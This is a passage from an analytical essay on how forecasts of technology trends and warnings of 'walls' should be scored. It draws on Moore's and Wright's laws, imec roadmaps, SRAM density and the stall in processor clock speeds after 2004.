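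Farmer and Lafond compared this scenario with a simple extrapolation of the growth in solar energy, which reached 20% of all energy consumption by 2027. By 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, so the agency's figure for 2050 looks much too low. But electricity is only about a fifth of all energy use, so by 2027 the extrapolation will have missed by far more than the agency did. People who cite solar as a success for trend lines usually leave this out. The experts expected the growth to stop too soon, and the trend line, which cannot represent a slowdown, overshot. Farmer and Lafond warned that production seems to depart from exponential growth more often than cost does.

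Neither set of examples is a fair sample. Alexander picked solar power and birth rates because forecasts of a slowdown had failed, while nails and airspeed appear above because those trends stalled. Together, the examples refute the claims that trends always continue and that they always flatten on schedule. Estimating how often each outcome occurs requires data collected for another purpose.

*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* scored predictions of breakthrough technologies that MIT's Technology Review had published before anyone knew the outcomes, and found the predictions poor. Well-informed people had expected these technologies to succeed. The finding concerns the risk facing a young technology rather than one with decades of growth behind it, but it is a reminder that many candidates fail before anyone fits a curve to the survivors.

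### Studies of many technologies

The largest tests of technology trends started from a public database of costs at the Santa Fe Institute. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested which of six formulas would have best predicted the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer.

The first is a generalized Moore's law, in which the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage each year:

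cost = a × e^(−mt)

The second is Wright's law, named after an engineer who studied aircraft production in 1936. In this version cost depends on x, the total number of units made so far, and the passage of time has no effect of its own:

cost = b × x^(−w)

Nagy and colleagues tested the formulas by hindcasting. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past year, forecast later costs and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The results were close because total production usually grew exponentially too. If x grows as e^(gt), then under Wright's law cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is the same curve as Moore's law with m = wg.

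The two laws disagree when production stops growing, because Wright's law then predicts that progress will slow and Moore's law doesn't. Knowing which is right would be most useful in this case, but the database can't show which is right because it contains too few technologies whose production departed from exponential growth.

Forecast errors grew steadily the further ahead the forecasts looked. The square root of the typical logarithmic error rose by about 2.5% for each year ahead. In the same study, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of household solar electricity. They expected it to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. At the top of the 2030 range, there would be almost no progress in the 2020s, which would be an error of ordinary size under their method.

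Farmer and Lafond later used a slightly different method on an overlapping set of data. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here μ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and n is a random shock. The shocks accumulate, so a bad year pushes all later costs up instead of leaving the old trend line in place. If one estimates μ from m past changes and forecasts τ years ahead, the variance of the error is proportional to

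τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from not knowing the true μ. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years, and the errors grew with τ about as predicted. But the average squared error was about twice what independent shocks would produce, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. They adjusted the model for this.

They acknowledge that trends sometimes break, but find the breaks too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. This finding supports people who extrapolate, and it is based on many technologies rather than one famous case. The model also gives probabilities, which the informal argument from Moore's law does not. For solar modules, it gave a chance of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013. The same formula implies a chance of about 20% that the price would fall at less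 than half its old rate over those 17 years, so a marked slowdown would not be unusual.

For computer hardware the implied chances are lower, because past progress was so fast. Given the drift and volatility Farmer and Lafond report, the chance that the price would fall at less than half its old rate over the next ten years is about 11% for DRAM, 4% for hard disks and 2% for transistors. Progress in DRAM and hard disks did slow sharply, though the slowdown was measured in density rather than price. Two unlikely slowdowns among three related technologies may be bad luck, or the model, which assumes constant drift, may understate the chance of a slowdown in technologies that depend on making things smaller.

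The choice of data may make the trends look better than they are. Nagy and colleagues included every technology they could find with at least ten unbroken years of figures for both price and production. This is better than choosing famous successes, but products that failed early rarely leave such records. Production seldom fell by much in the database, which suggests that most of the technologies were still in demand when their data ended.

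Farmer and Lafond deliberately applied a second filter because they were interested in technologies that improve. They began with 66 and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. The 13 included nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and crude oil, petrol, corn and refined sugar. Farmer and Lafond applied the significance test to each technology's whole history, including the years they later forecast as if the outcomes were unknown. A technology that improved for ten years and then got worse for ten could therefore fail the test, which would remove its worst forecasts from the results. The results changed little when they removed half of the technologies at random, but this check covered only the 53 that remained, so it can't show how including the other 13 would have changed the results.

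The end dates matter as well. Chemicals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and much of the chemical data stops abruptly because it comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. A year later, the oil crisis drove up the cost of the industry's main raw material. If the long decline in chemical prices hit a wall in 1973, these series end too early to show it.

Even in this favourable sample, progress at long horizons was slightly slower than forecast. The difference was not significant for forecasts of up to 11 years, and beyond that there were fewer technologies to test. This is weak evidence that trends tend to slow, and it would probably be stronger if the data included more abandoned technologies.

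Later work has mostly confirmed this picture, but it has not removed the selection effect. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law only slightly outperforms Moore's, and that when one of them predicts too much progress, the other usually does too. Switching formulas therefore offers little protection against a wall. Progress can also become faster than the earlier trend. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit has followed Wright's law closely, but that since about 2010 it has fallen faster for each increase in cumulative mass launched. Its central forecast is a fall from roughly $3,800 per kilogram to $1,600 by the end of the decade and $300 in 2040. This forecast assumes that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the kind of condition that a plain trend line doesn't show.

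Two studies from 2026 suggest that smooth curves are also misleading because they hide sudden jumps in progress. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026) followed the best results in nine fields, from materials discovery to Formula 1 racing, and found that progress depends on the interplay of radical resets and small refinements. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million electronic components from two distributors' catalogues. For each of 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of a memory chip, they tracked the level that only the best 1% of products reached, and counted a rise of more than about 26% as a substantial advance. Almost 78% of the bursts of advance lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for 79% of the total gain on average.

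M'Hamdi and Jeong's larger sample of 204 capabilities has a filter like Farmer and Lafond's. Of 661 candidates with enough data, 105 had changed too little to qualify, so the sample underrepresents capabilities that stood still throughout. Flat years were common even among capabilities that did improve, so a flat year at the frontier is poor evidence of a wall. M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to predict the next advance from the state of the market, including the number of competing manufacturers and changes in the rest of the products. These forecasts were no better than those based on the frontier's own history.

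## How warnings are remembered and scored

A full list of technologies would remove one selection effect but would still leave the one that comes from collecting predictions about them. A prediction gets into the record only if people remember it and decide whether it came true, and both steps favour some predictions over others.

### Which predictions people remember

People repeat wrong predictions because they are funny, but they stop thinking of correct ones as predictions once these become ordinary facts. Moore's 1975 forecast of a slowdown was so accurate that people now call the slower rate Moore's law. Bob Colwell's forecast for 2022 was also fairly accurate, but people don't repeat it the way they repeat the wrong ones.

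Suppose engineers gave 100 dated warnings, of which 80 failed and 20 came true. If later writers quote a quarter of the failures and a twentieth of the successes, their readers will see 20 failures and one success. The true failure rate is 80%, but it looks like 95%. In general,

odds of failure among quoted warnings = true odds × (share of failures quoted / share of successes quoted)

Here the true odds are 4 to 1 and the quoting ratio is 5, so the quoted odds are 20 to 1. A longer list of quotations would have the same odds. Recovering the true odds requires the quoting ratio, which is unknown for chips. Hutcheson's record of 38:0 has a similar weakness, since he kept the score himself.

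Other selection effects make pessimists look more accurate. A warning without a date can never be counted as a failure, but its author can claim success whenever something slows down. Jensen Huang had declared Moore's law finished by 2021 and was still saying so years later. People can count him as right by citing the cost of transistors or wrong by citing their number.

Failed promises are also easy to forget. A roadmap that gives a date for a new technology is an optimistic prediction, and when the date slips, the publisher issues a new roadmap. imec, a Belgian institute that develops chip technology with the large manufacturers, has done this with the complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), which stacks the two types of transistor that logic circuits need instead of placing them side by side. An earlier roadmap had CFETs arriving in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec Reveals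 Sub-1nm Transistor Roadmap, 3D-Stacked CMOS 2.0 Plans*. By May 2026 imec expected them in about 2033. That November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, gave 2036 as the date for commercial use, according to a Chinese news report, 快科技's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026).

Whole nodes have slipped too. Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age* reported that imec planned to reach its 0.2 nm node in 2036. A later roadmap moved the date to 2039, and PC Gamer's *New chip industry roadmap predicts true 10 nm silicon won't arrive until* took that roadmap as evidence that Moore's law was alive and the pessimists were wrong. But a roadmap is only a plan, and imec now expects the node around 2041. A tally of the pessimists' missed dates should also include the optimists'.

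### Warnings that bring about the remedy

From the 1990s, chip companies published a joint roadmap that listed what each coming generation of chips would require. The roadmap coloured a requirement red if nobody yet knew how to meet it in manufacturing, and engineers called a long stretch of red the "red brick wall". A red entry was a good warning because it gave a metric and a date. It was also a request for help, because it showed toolmakers and research funders which solutions the whole industry would soon want to buy.

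John Hennessy, a computer scientist and former president of Stanford, described this roadmap as a "widely accepted plan" in slides the university published in 2026. He said it had lasted 25 years and ended ten years earlier because the job had become too hard. A successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, still publishes targets.

imec issues warnings of the same kind. Luc Van den hove, its chief executive at the time, said that traditional scaling was hitting many walls, including power, heat and cost, and that the industry would have to develop technology "to tear down those walls", according to imec. Another of its roadmaps listed five walls and argued that no company could get past them alone, but that cooperation would keep Moore's law going (imec calls this its key message). Of course, an institute that sells joint research has reasons both to announce walls and to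 promise that research will remove them. That doesn't make the obstacles imaginary.

People who quote a warning like this tend to drop its condition. The full claim is that the trend will end by some date unless somebody solves a particular problem. If somebody solves it and the trend continues, the claim may still have been true.

Suppose engineers find 20 obstacles, each of which would stop the trend if nobody dealt with it. They warn about all 20, companies pay for research on each, and the research succeeds 19 times. By the usual count, 95% of the warnings failed, although every one was correct about what would happen without the research. A forecaster can reasonably apply the 95% figure to the next obstacle as long as companies keep paying and the problems don't get harder, but an executive deciding whether to pay can't use it. If she cancels the next research programme because 95% of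 past warnings failed, the obstacle will stop the trend.

So these warnings support the claim that people have usually been willing and able to remove this sort of obstacle, but not the stronger claim that walls fall by themselves. The airspeed record shows that people may stop being willing.

Forecasters can also abuse this defence, since anyone whose prediction failed could claim that their warning prompted the solution. The defence is convincing only if the warning named a particular obstacle and people developed a remedy for it because they took the warning seriously. Most of the early forecasts about optical lithography probably don't qualify, since the experts seem to have made an ordinary mistake about lenses.

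Warnings can also help cause what they predict. If investors believe a technology is finished and move their money elsewhere, progress may stop for lack of funding, and the warning will be recorded as correct even though the wall was avoidable.

### A moving target

People have used "Moore's law" to mean the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest, the number on the most complex chips, transistor density and the speed of computers, and they have put its doubling time at one year, 18 months and two years. *The Great Divergence*, a blog post by Chang for the chip designer MediaTek, describes how people came to confuse Dave House's estimate of performance with Moore's count of transistors. Over a decade, an industry that doubled its transistor count exactly every two years would miss the 18-month target by a factor of three.

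Whether a warning proved right can depend on what we take it to mean. The head of SanDisk forecast, 17 years ahead, that a "brick wall" would come in 2014. The forecast was wrong if we judge it by Intel's processors, but SanDisk made flash memory, which stores data in phones and memory cards. In the mid-2010s, flash makers stopped shrinking their flat memory cells at around 15 nm and started stacking cells in layers instead. If he meant that flash cells would stop shrinking, he was right to within a year or two. If he meant that the amount of data on a flash chip would stop growing, he was wrong, because stacking let it keep growing.

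imec's roadmap of May 2026 allows a more exact comparison. Designers assemble logic circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that all have the same height. The width of a cell depends mainly on the gate pitch, the distance between the centres of neighbouring gates. Multiplying the pitch by the cell height gives a common proxy for the area that a piece of logic takes up. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, except for the last column, which follows from them. The A in a node's name stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre.

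| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Area compared with N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 100% |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 82% |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 65% |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 53% |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 42% |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 31% |

A warning today that chips will hit a wall in about 2030 could be scored as right or wrong, depending on the metric. It is right for gate pitch, which on the roadmap stays at 42 nm for around five years and then shrinks by only 3 nm. It is wrong for density, because shorter cells let designers fit about 50% more logic into the same area between the A10 and A5 nodes. If the standard is density doubling every two years, chips have already hit the wall. The roadmap shows density rising about 3.2-fold between 2026 and 2038, which means doubling roughly every seven years, while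 doubling every two years would give a 64-fold rise.

Tom's Hardware reached both verdicts in one article. It called the stalled pitch "almost an admission" that classical scaling was slowing, then took the shrinking cells as proof that "Moore's Law is still here." Years earlier, An Steegen of imec had similarly said that the number of transistors was still doubling but that the "happy scaling" of earlier decades, in which each doubling came at the same cost, had ended 10 to 12 years before she spoke.

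In its newest meaning, Moore's law covers the whole package rather than a single piece of silicon. In imec's CMOS 2.0 plan, a processor is a vertical stack of layers, and makers use the most advanced process only for the layers that benefit from it. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) points out that earlier imec roadmaps had no row for this. Some of this technology is already on sale. Huawei used a stacked logic design to raise the density of a phone processor by 53.5%, to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, 快科技 reported. Stacking does put more computation in a phone, but two layers of silicon can hold twice as many transistors as one without any transistor getting smaller. A law about packages can therefore hold for as long as someone will pay for more layers and can cool them.

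imec's *Is Moore's law dead?* gives the answer that the law is still valid "in some ways", but evolving. A law that evolves whenever the old version fails can't tell us whether the people who predicted the failure were wrong.

Node names also make warnings harder to score. *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform* (Chen, 2026) reported that IBM had unveiled a 0.7 nm technology in June 2026. Nothing on the chip measures 0.7 nm, so IBM broke the 1 nm barrier only in the node's name. IBM has also only demonstrated the technology, and hopes to mass-produce it within about five years. A warning that nobody would ever get below 1 nm could therefore be scored as failed, still pending or meaningless, depending on how one reads it.

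### Where density stands

The best new data on transistor counts come from a public database of processors that MIT released on 17 November 2026. Koomey and Zachary Schmidt began compiling the data about five years earlier, with money from a client at Sony PlayStation who wanted to show his engineers the recent trends, and later worked with Neil Thompson of MIT (Koomey, 2026, *MIT processor database just released*). The database covers general-purpose processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs), the type that also runs most AI.

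The slowdown that Koomey reported in October comes from this database. He took the geometric mean of CPU transistor counts for each year from 1975 to 2025, which keeps a few giant chips from dominating the average, and compared it with a line that doubles every two years. Our World in Data's *Transistors per microprocessor*, however, links to an article whose title says that the law has accurately predicted transistor counts over the last 50 years.

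The choice of chips could explain much of this disagreement. Doubling the 2,300 transistors of Intel's 4004 every two years from 1971 would give 77 billion by 2021, and Apple's M1 Max, a large laptop processor from that year, had 57 billion. The biggest chips stayed close to the line for 50 years, even if the average CPU has since fallen behind. But the M1 Max has about 36 times the area of the 4004, so although it has about 25 million times as many transistors, its density is only about 700,000 times higher. Someone who warned in 1971 that density couldn't keep doubling every two years would have been right, but would seem wrong to anyone looking at a graph of transistor counts for the largest chips.

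Density has also stopped rising for one important part of the chip, the static random-access memory (SRAM) that holds the data a processor is working on. SRAM is much faster than the DRAM outside the processor and uses six transistors per bit. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, brought its 5 nm process into volume production in 2020, and the densest SRAM cell in that process took up 0.021 square micrometres. The cell was the same size in N3E, the 3 nm process that most of TSMC's customers adopted from 2023. TSMC and Intel both expect about 38 megabits per square millimetre from their next generation, a gain of just under 20%. If density had kept doubling every two and a half years, it would have quadrupled between 2020 and 2025.

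Logic kept shrinking during those years, so logic density alone overstates the progress of whole chips. On a chip that is half logic and half SRAM, making the logic 60% denser while the memory stays the same raises the overall density by only 23%. The roadmap's plan is to move memory onto the interposer, a slice of silicon that sits under the processor and connects it to other chips. According to *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation*, memory density there should rise from about 40 megabits per square millimetre today to 300 by 2041. If that works, people may remember the SRAM wall as another false alarm, even if the SRAM cell itself hardly shrinks.

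### An essay and its author's grades

The 2021 LessWrong essay that treated past false alarms as a reason for caution is a good test of these problems because its author graded it four years later. It argued that AI developers would be able to keep getting much more computation, partly because progress in transistor density was holding up better than most people believed.

The essay's main evidence was a graph of density over 50 years. The essay said that density had risen by a factor of more than 30 million and had doubled every 2.5 years. The two figures can't both be right. A 30-million-fold gain in 50 years takes almost 25 doublings, or one every two years. Doubling every 2.5 years gives only 20 doublings, a gain of about a million-fold.

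The doubling time seems to be the correct figure. The 4004 had about 190 transistors per square millimetre, and Apple's A14, a phone chip from 2020, had about 134 million. Density therefore grew by a factor of about 700,000, doubling every 2.5 years. The factor of 30 million is close to the growth in the *number* of transistors on the largest chips, so the error may come from mixing up the two metrics. The essay's argument doesn't depend on the larger figure, but that figure greatly overstates an already large gain.

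In 2021 the author thought the graph contradicted the common view that Moore's law was already slowing. Four years later the densest chips were only about 35% denser than Apple's M1, the benchmark from late 2020. At that pace density would take more than 11 years to double. The comparison is a little unfair, because the M1 was above the trend and the first chips from TSMC's 2 nm process had not yet come out. Even allowing for both points, the author found a "stark lack of progress", which was compatible with either side's view but favoured those who had expected trouble. The author also admitted underestimating how serious the SRAM problem would become.

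The essay did better in predicting that spending on AI hardware could grow enormously, which it did. Its claim that better transistors would make AI faster was hard to grade, because AI processors improved so much through specialization that the author couldn't tell how much the transistors had contributed. It was too early to judge the essay's view of 3D stacking of logic. The author had placed too much weight on the number of ideas for new kinds of memory. New nanotechnologies succeed so rarely that having ten possible solutions to a problem was less useful than it sounded. Optimists who answer a warning with a list of technologies in the laboratory should probably give such lists less weight for the same reason.

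One of the essay's reasons for optimism was that the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems still had years of shrinking ahead. In 2021, the roadmap's target date for a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring parallel lines) of 8 nm was 2028, seven years away. By the time of the review four years later, the target had slipped to 2033, eight years away, with 7 nm due in 2034. Predicted dates for the end of Moore's law have often been pushed back in the same way.

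Here too, whether the delay counts against the essay depends on the metric. According to the roadmap, better packaging and design had reduced the need for a smaller pitch. Moving the power wiring to the back of the chip, for example, saves space without shrinking anything. The essay leaves open whether the industry had reached a plateau or had just kept finding easier ways to improve.

The easiest prediction to grade came from a reader in the comments, who gave a 65% chance that standard AI processors would perform about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of 100 times. The essay's author was more pessimistic. After four years the gain was about 2.9-fold, on course for about eightfold by 2028. Grading was still complicated because the reader had specified the hardware but not the numerical precision, and AI chips had shifted much of their work to less precise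 numbers, which take less energy to process.

### A rule for scoring

A warning can be scored fairly if it answers the first three of these questions, and the score should also record the answer to the fourth.

1. Metric: what exactly will stop improving?
2. Date: by when?
3. Threshold: how slow does progress have to become before it counts as a wall?
4. Cost of the remedy: if the trend continued, what did people have to develop and pay for to keep it going?

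Few forecasters say how much slowing would count as a wall, so the scorer usually has to set a threshold, preferably before looking at the outcome. A reasonable default is to say a wall held if the metric improved at less than half its earlier rate over the five years after the predicted date. With a shorter period, the scorer would count too many false walls, because technologies often advance in bursts with flat years in between.

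The fourth question separates two kinds of failed warning. If the trend continued at no unusual cost, the forecaster was wrong. If it continued because companies spent heavily to remove the obstacle the forecaster had identified, the forecaster was right about the obstacle but misjudged how companies would respond. Both count as failures in a tally of how often trends survive, but only the first kind suggests that the next warning is safe to ignore.

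By this rule, imec's own roadmap shows logic density hitting a wall. Density used to double about every 2.5 years, so the threshold is a doubling time of five years, and the roadmap implies seven. A prediction that growth in logic density would slow sharply from 2026 will be right even if imec meets every date on the roadmap. A prediction about transistors per package would need a separate score, because stacking may keep that number rising.

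Optimistic forecasts should be scored the same way as warnings. In 2020 imec predicted that density would roughly follow Moore's law for the next eight to ten years. This forecast is better than most because it has a metric and a date, although "roughly" leaves the threshold open. Doubling every two years would multiply density by 16 in eight years, and even half that rate would multiply it by four. Density rose by 35% in the first five years, so it would have to triple by 2028 to reach the lower figure. On imec's current roadmap, the area of a logic cell shrinks by 18% between 2026 and 2028.

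## Clock speed: a predicted wall that held

A processor's clock is an electrical signal that switches on and off at a steady rate and keeps the circuits in step. A chip running at 1 gigahertz (GHz) goes through a billion of these cycles every second. While clock speeds were rising, old programs ran faster on new computers without anyone rewriting them. Predictions about clock speed are easier to check than predictions about Moore's law because the meaning of "clock speed" has hardly changed in 50 years.

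Intel's 4004 of 1971 ran at up to 740 kHz, according to *CPU DB* (Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues). By the end of 2004, Intel was selling a Pentium 4 that ran at 3.8 GHz, about 5,000 times as fast. Clock speeds had doubled every 2.7 years on average. Gelsinger, then a senior Intel engineer, described in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) how speeds levelled off in the mid-1980s. They picked up again when the industry switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that uses much less power, and then rose 50-fold in a decade. Better manufacturing raised speeds about 13-fold, and better processor design raised them another fourfold.

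Clock speeds have risen very slowly since 2004. In March 2024, Intel (2024) advertised a 6.2 GHz chip as the world's fastest desktop processor. The desktop chips of its main rival, AMD, have topped out at 5.7 GHz since 2022, and TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* treated a rumour that the next ones might pass 6 GHz as news in December 2026. Going from 3.8 to 6.2 GHz in a little over 19 years means doubling about every 27 years. At the old rate, processors would now run at more than 1,000 GHz. Even the small gain depends partly on which speed is counted, since Intel's chip reaches 6.2 GHz only in bursts and on a few of its cores. Its base speed, which it can sustain under a heavy load at its rated power, is 3.2 GHz, lower than the Pentium 4's.

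### Dennard scaling and why it ended

Clock speeds rose for so long because smaller transistors switched faster without making the chip hotter. Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM explained why in a 1974 paper that the National Research Council's *The New Global Ecosystem in Advanced Computing* (2012) calls a classic.

Switching a transistor on means putting electric charge on its gate, and switching it off means draining the charge away. The amount of charge needed per volt is the capacitance, C. If V is the voltage and f is the number of times per second that the transistor switches on and off, then

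power per transistor = C × V² × f

Now suppose engineers divide every dimension of the transistor, and the voltage, by the same factor k.

- Capacitance falls by a factor of k. It is proportional to the area of the gate, which shrinks by k², divided by the thickness of the insulation beneath it, which shrinks by k.
- Frequency can rise by a factor of k. The time needed to switch is the charge, C × V, divided by the current. The charge falls by k² and the current by k, so switching takes 1/k as long.
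- Power per transistor falls by k², because (1/k) × (1/k²) × k = 1/k².
- Density rises by k², because each transistor takes up 1/k² of the area.

The last two effects cancel, so power per unit of area stays constant. For a typical generation, k was about 1.4, so chipmakers could put twice as many transistors in the same area and run them 40% faster without the chip giving off more heat.

All of this depends on lowering the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed while everything else changes as before, power per transistor is multiplied by (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, so it doesn't fall. Power per unit of area then rises by a factor of k², about doubling with each generation. If the clock speed also stays fixed, power per unit of area still rises by 40% per generation, because each transistor's power falls only by a factor of k while density rises by a factor of k².

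Voltages did fall for a while. Intel's Pentium of 1993 used 5 volts and its Pentium 4 of 2000 used 1.7, according to a list Intel supplied for AnandTech's *Facts from Intel*. But the fastest desktop chips still need more than 1 volt at their top speeds.

The voltage stopped falling because of leakage. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a certain threshold, but a little current gets through even below the threshold. If designers lower the supply voltage and leave the threshold alone, the transistor becomes slow, because the current it delivers when on depends on the gap between the two. They therefore have to lower the threshold as well, and this makes the leakage grow exponentially. In an ideal transistor at room temperature, each 60 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) cut from the threshold multiplies the leakage by ten. Cutting 100 millivolts multiplies it by

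10^(100/60) ≈ 46

Real transistors respond less sharply. If a tenfold change in leakage takes 80 to 100 millivolts, the same cut multiplies leakage by 10 to 18, though these transistors also leak more to begin with. A chip with hundreds of millions of transistors can't absorb many increases of this size.

The 60-millivolt figure comes from the random thermal motion of electrons, which always gives a few of them enough energy to get past the barrier. It depends on temperature and doesn't shrink with the transistor. Dennard and his colleagues knew this in 1974. They wrote that leakage below the threshold would not scale as desired, which was a particular concern for memory chips because they lose data when charge leaks away. They also noted that shrinking a wire doesn't make signals cross it faster, because its resistance rises as its capacitance falls. They didn't say when these problems would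 become serious, so nobody can score the caveats as a warning. Voltages in 1974 were high enough for engineers to keep lowering them for about three decades.

### Warnings about heat and forecasts of 10 GHz

Gelsinger warned a conference of chip engineers in February 2001 that if designers changed nothing, chips would be as hot as a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and as hot as the sun's surface five years later, The Register reported in *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001). He was comparing heat per unit of area rather than temperature, according to IT World Canada's *Intel sees a roadblock ahead*. His written paper leaves out the reactor comparison, but it projects power consumption through 2008 and calls the result too high for any practical use. It recommends putting several processors on one chip, among other remedies.

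Other engineers gave nearer dates. In April, Corcoran (2001) reported that the most powerful processors could use more than 1,000 watts by 2004 unless someone rethought their design, and that many of the problems could arrive within about four years.

Yet Gelsinger ended his paper with a forecast that processors would run at 20 to 30 GHz in 2010. He introduced it by recalling that in 1989 he and his colleagues had predicted that the processor of 2000 would run at more than 250 MHz. The Pentium 4 came out in 2000 at 1.5 GHz, so they had been too cautious by a factor of about six. Intel's desktop chips of 2010 ran at less than 4 GHz, so the new forecast was too optimistic by a factor of at least five. He also predicted a billion transistors per chip, which was about right.

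Intel made several similar forecasts in these years.

- In December 2000 the company expected to build 10 GHz processors within five to ten years, as Bekker (2000), in *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*, reported.
- In June 2001 Intel (2001) expected speeds approaching 20 GHz in about 2007.
- In Tokyo, shortly before the 3 GHz Pentium 4 came out, Gelsinger predicted 15 GHz desktop chips by 2010, according to a news report copied into the forum thread *how is your 15 ghz pentium 5 doing*.

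People sometimes remember the first of these as a promise of 10 GHz by 2005, which is how AnandTech presented it. But 2005 was only the earliest date in Intel's press release, a copy of which is in *Intels 30 nanometer(s) transistor* (Miller, 2000). The latest date was 2010, and still nobody sells a 10 GHz processor.

Intel gave AnandTech enough detail about the 10 GHz chip to estimate its power use with the power formula. Compared with the Pentium 4 of 2000, the new chip would have 9.5 times as many transistors (400 million against 42 million) and run 6.7 times as fast. Lowering the voltage from 1.7 volts to 1 would multiply the power by 0.35, and shrinking the features from 180 nm to 70 nm would multiply it by 0.39. Together, these changes increase the power about 8.5-fold. The Pentium 4 used about 55 watts, so the new chip would have used about 470. Yet Intel claimed in its list that such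 chips would use significantly less power than existing ones. Even keeping the power at 55 watts would have required lowering the voltage to about 0.34 volts, close to the threshold voltage of the transistors of the time. The estimate is rough, because many of the extra transistors would have been memory, which uses less power than logic, and because the formula leaves out leakage, which would have added to the total.

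In November 2001, Intel called power and heat the biggest issues of the decade, but still aimed for ten times the speed with no increase in power (Intel 2001). One of its proposed remedies was a new insulating material that would reduce leakage through the gate more than 10,000-fold. Intel brought a material of this type into production in 2007, and it worked. But the material did not change the 60-millivolt rule, which governs the current that flows under the gate, and clock speeds stayed where they were.

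Journalists also had reasons to be optimistic. Markoff (2002), in *The Increase In Chip Speed Is Accelerating, Not Slowing*, reported in the New York Times that Intel had run part of a processor at 10 GHz in the laboratory. He wrote that the industry had again far exceeded the speeds its own designers had recently taken to be the limit. Transistor gates were already 90 nm long, while the industry's roadmap had expected them to be no shorter than 140 nm by then. Markoff was applying the argument from failed warnings to clock speed less than three years before it stalled. His facts were right, but a shorter gate tends to leak more current as well as switch faster, so the success he described was also making the heat problem worse.

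In May 2004, Markoff reported that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall" (quoted in MacDailyNews, *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors*, 2004). Intel abandoned two advanced chip projects, Tejas and Jayhawk, disbanded one of its most advanced design groups, and turned to putting several processors on a chip. According to IT World Canada, a spokesman denied that engineering difficulties were the reason and said that moving to dual-core chips sooner made more business sense. The two explanations are compatible, because a chip that is easy enough to make can still be hard to sell if it runs too hot.

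That October Intel also gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4. Singer (2004), in *Intel Abandons 4GHz Pentium Plans*, quoted a spokesman who said that Intel could manufacture the chip but would need more resources to make it in high volume. Intel didn't sell a desktop processor with a base speed of 4 GHz until 2014.

Faster clocks than this are physically possible. IBM was selling 5 GHz processors by 2008 for expensive servers with better cooling, and hobbyists using liquid helium have pushed desktop chips past 9 GHz. The wall was set by how much heat ordinary customers would pay to remove, so it could move somewhat.

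### Scoring the warnings

These engineers made predictions about power, and none of them explicitly predicted that clock speed would stall. Intel announced its thermal wall in 2004, close to the date of about 2005 given in Corcoran. For clock speed, the half-rate threshold from the previous section is a doubling time of 5.4 years. The actual doubling time since 2004 has been about 27 years, so the wall held by a wide margin.

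Gelsinger's comparison with a nuclear reactor is harder to score because he attached a condition. Chips never got that hot, but he was right about the obstacle, and the industry changed its designs using one of the remedies he recommended. Counting his warning as a failure would therefore be a mistake. The remedy kept chips cool enough to sell, but it didn't bring back the growth in clock speed.

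Intel's clock-speed forecasts from 2000 to 2002 were all too optimistic, even though the company probably had the best information in the world on the subject. Anyone who had taken the warnings about heat seriously would have been better prepared for 2004 than someone relying on the age of the trend, which implied about a 6% chance of a stall within two years. But understanding the obstacle wasn't enough to forecast its effect. Gelsinger understood the power problem as well as anyone and still expected clock speeds to rise more than tenfold in a decade.

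### Several cores instead of a faster one

The usual reply is that the industry got around the wall by putting more cores on each chip. A core is a complete processor, and Intel and AMD have sold desktop chips with two or more since 2005. A faster clock generally needs a higher voltage, and a core's power use is proportional to the square of its voltage times its clock speed. If voltage and clock speed rise in proportion, power use therefore rises with the cube of clock speed. Slowing a core to 80% of its full speed cuts its power use to about half (0.8³ = 0.51). Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and can do up to 1.6 times as much work.

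Two cores are also a better use of silicon than one larger core. Gelsinger cited a rule of thumb from his colleague Fred Pollack that doubling the area of a processor design multiplies its performance by only about 1.4. Using the same extra area for a second core can double the work done, if both cores have work to do.

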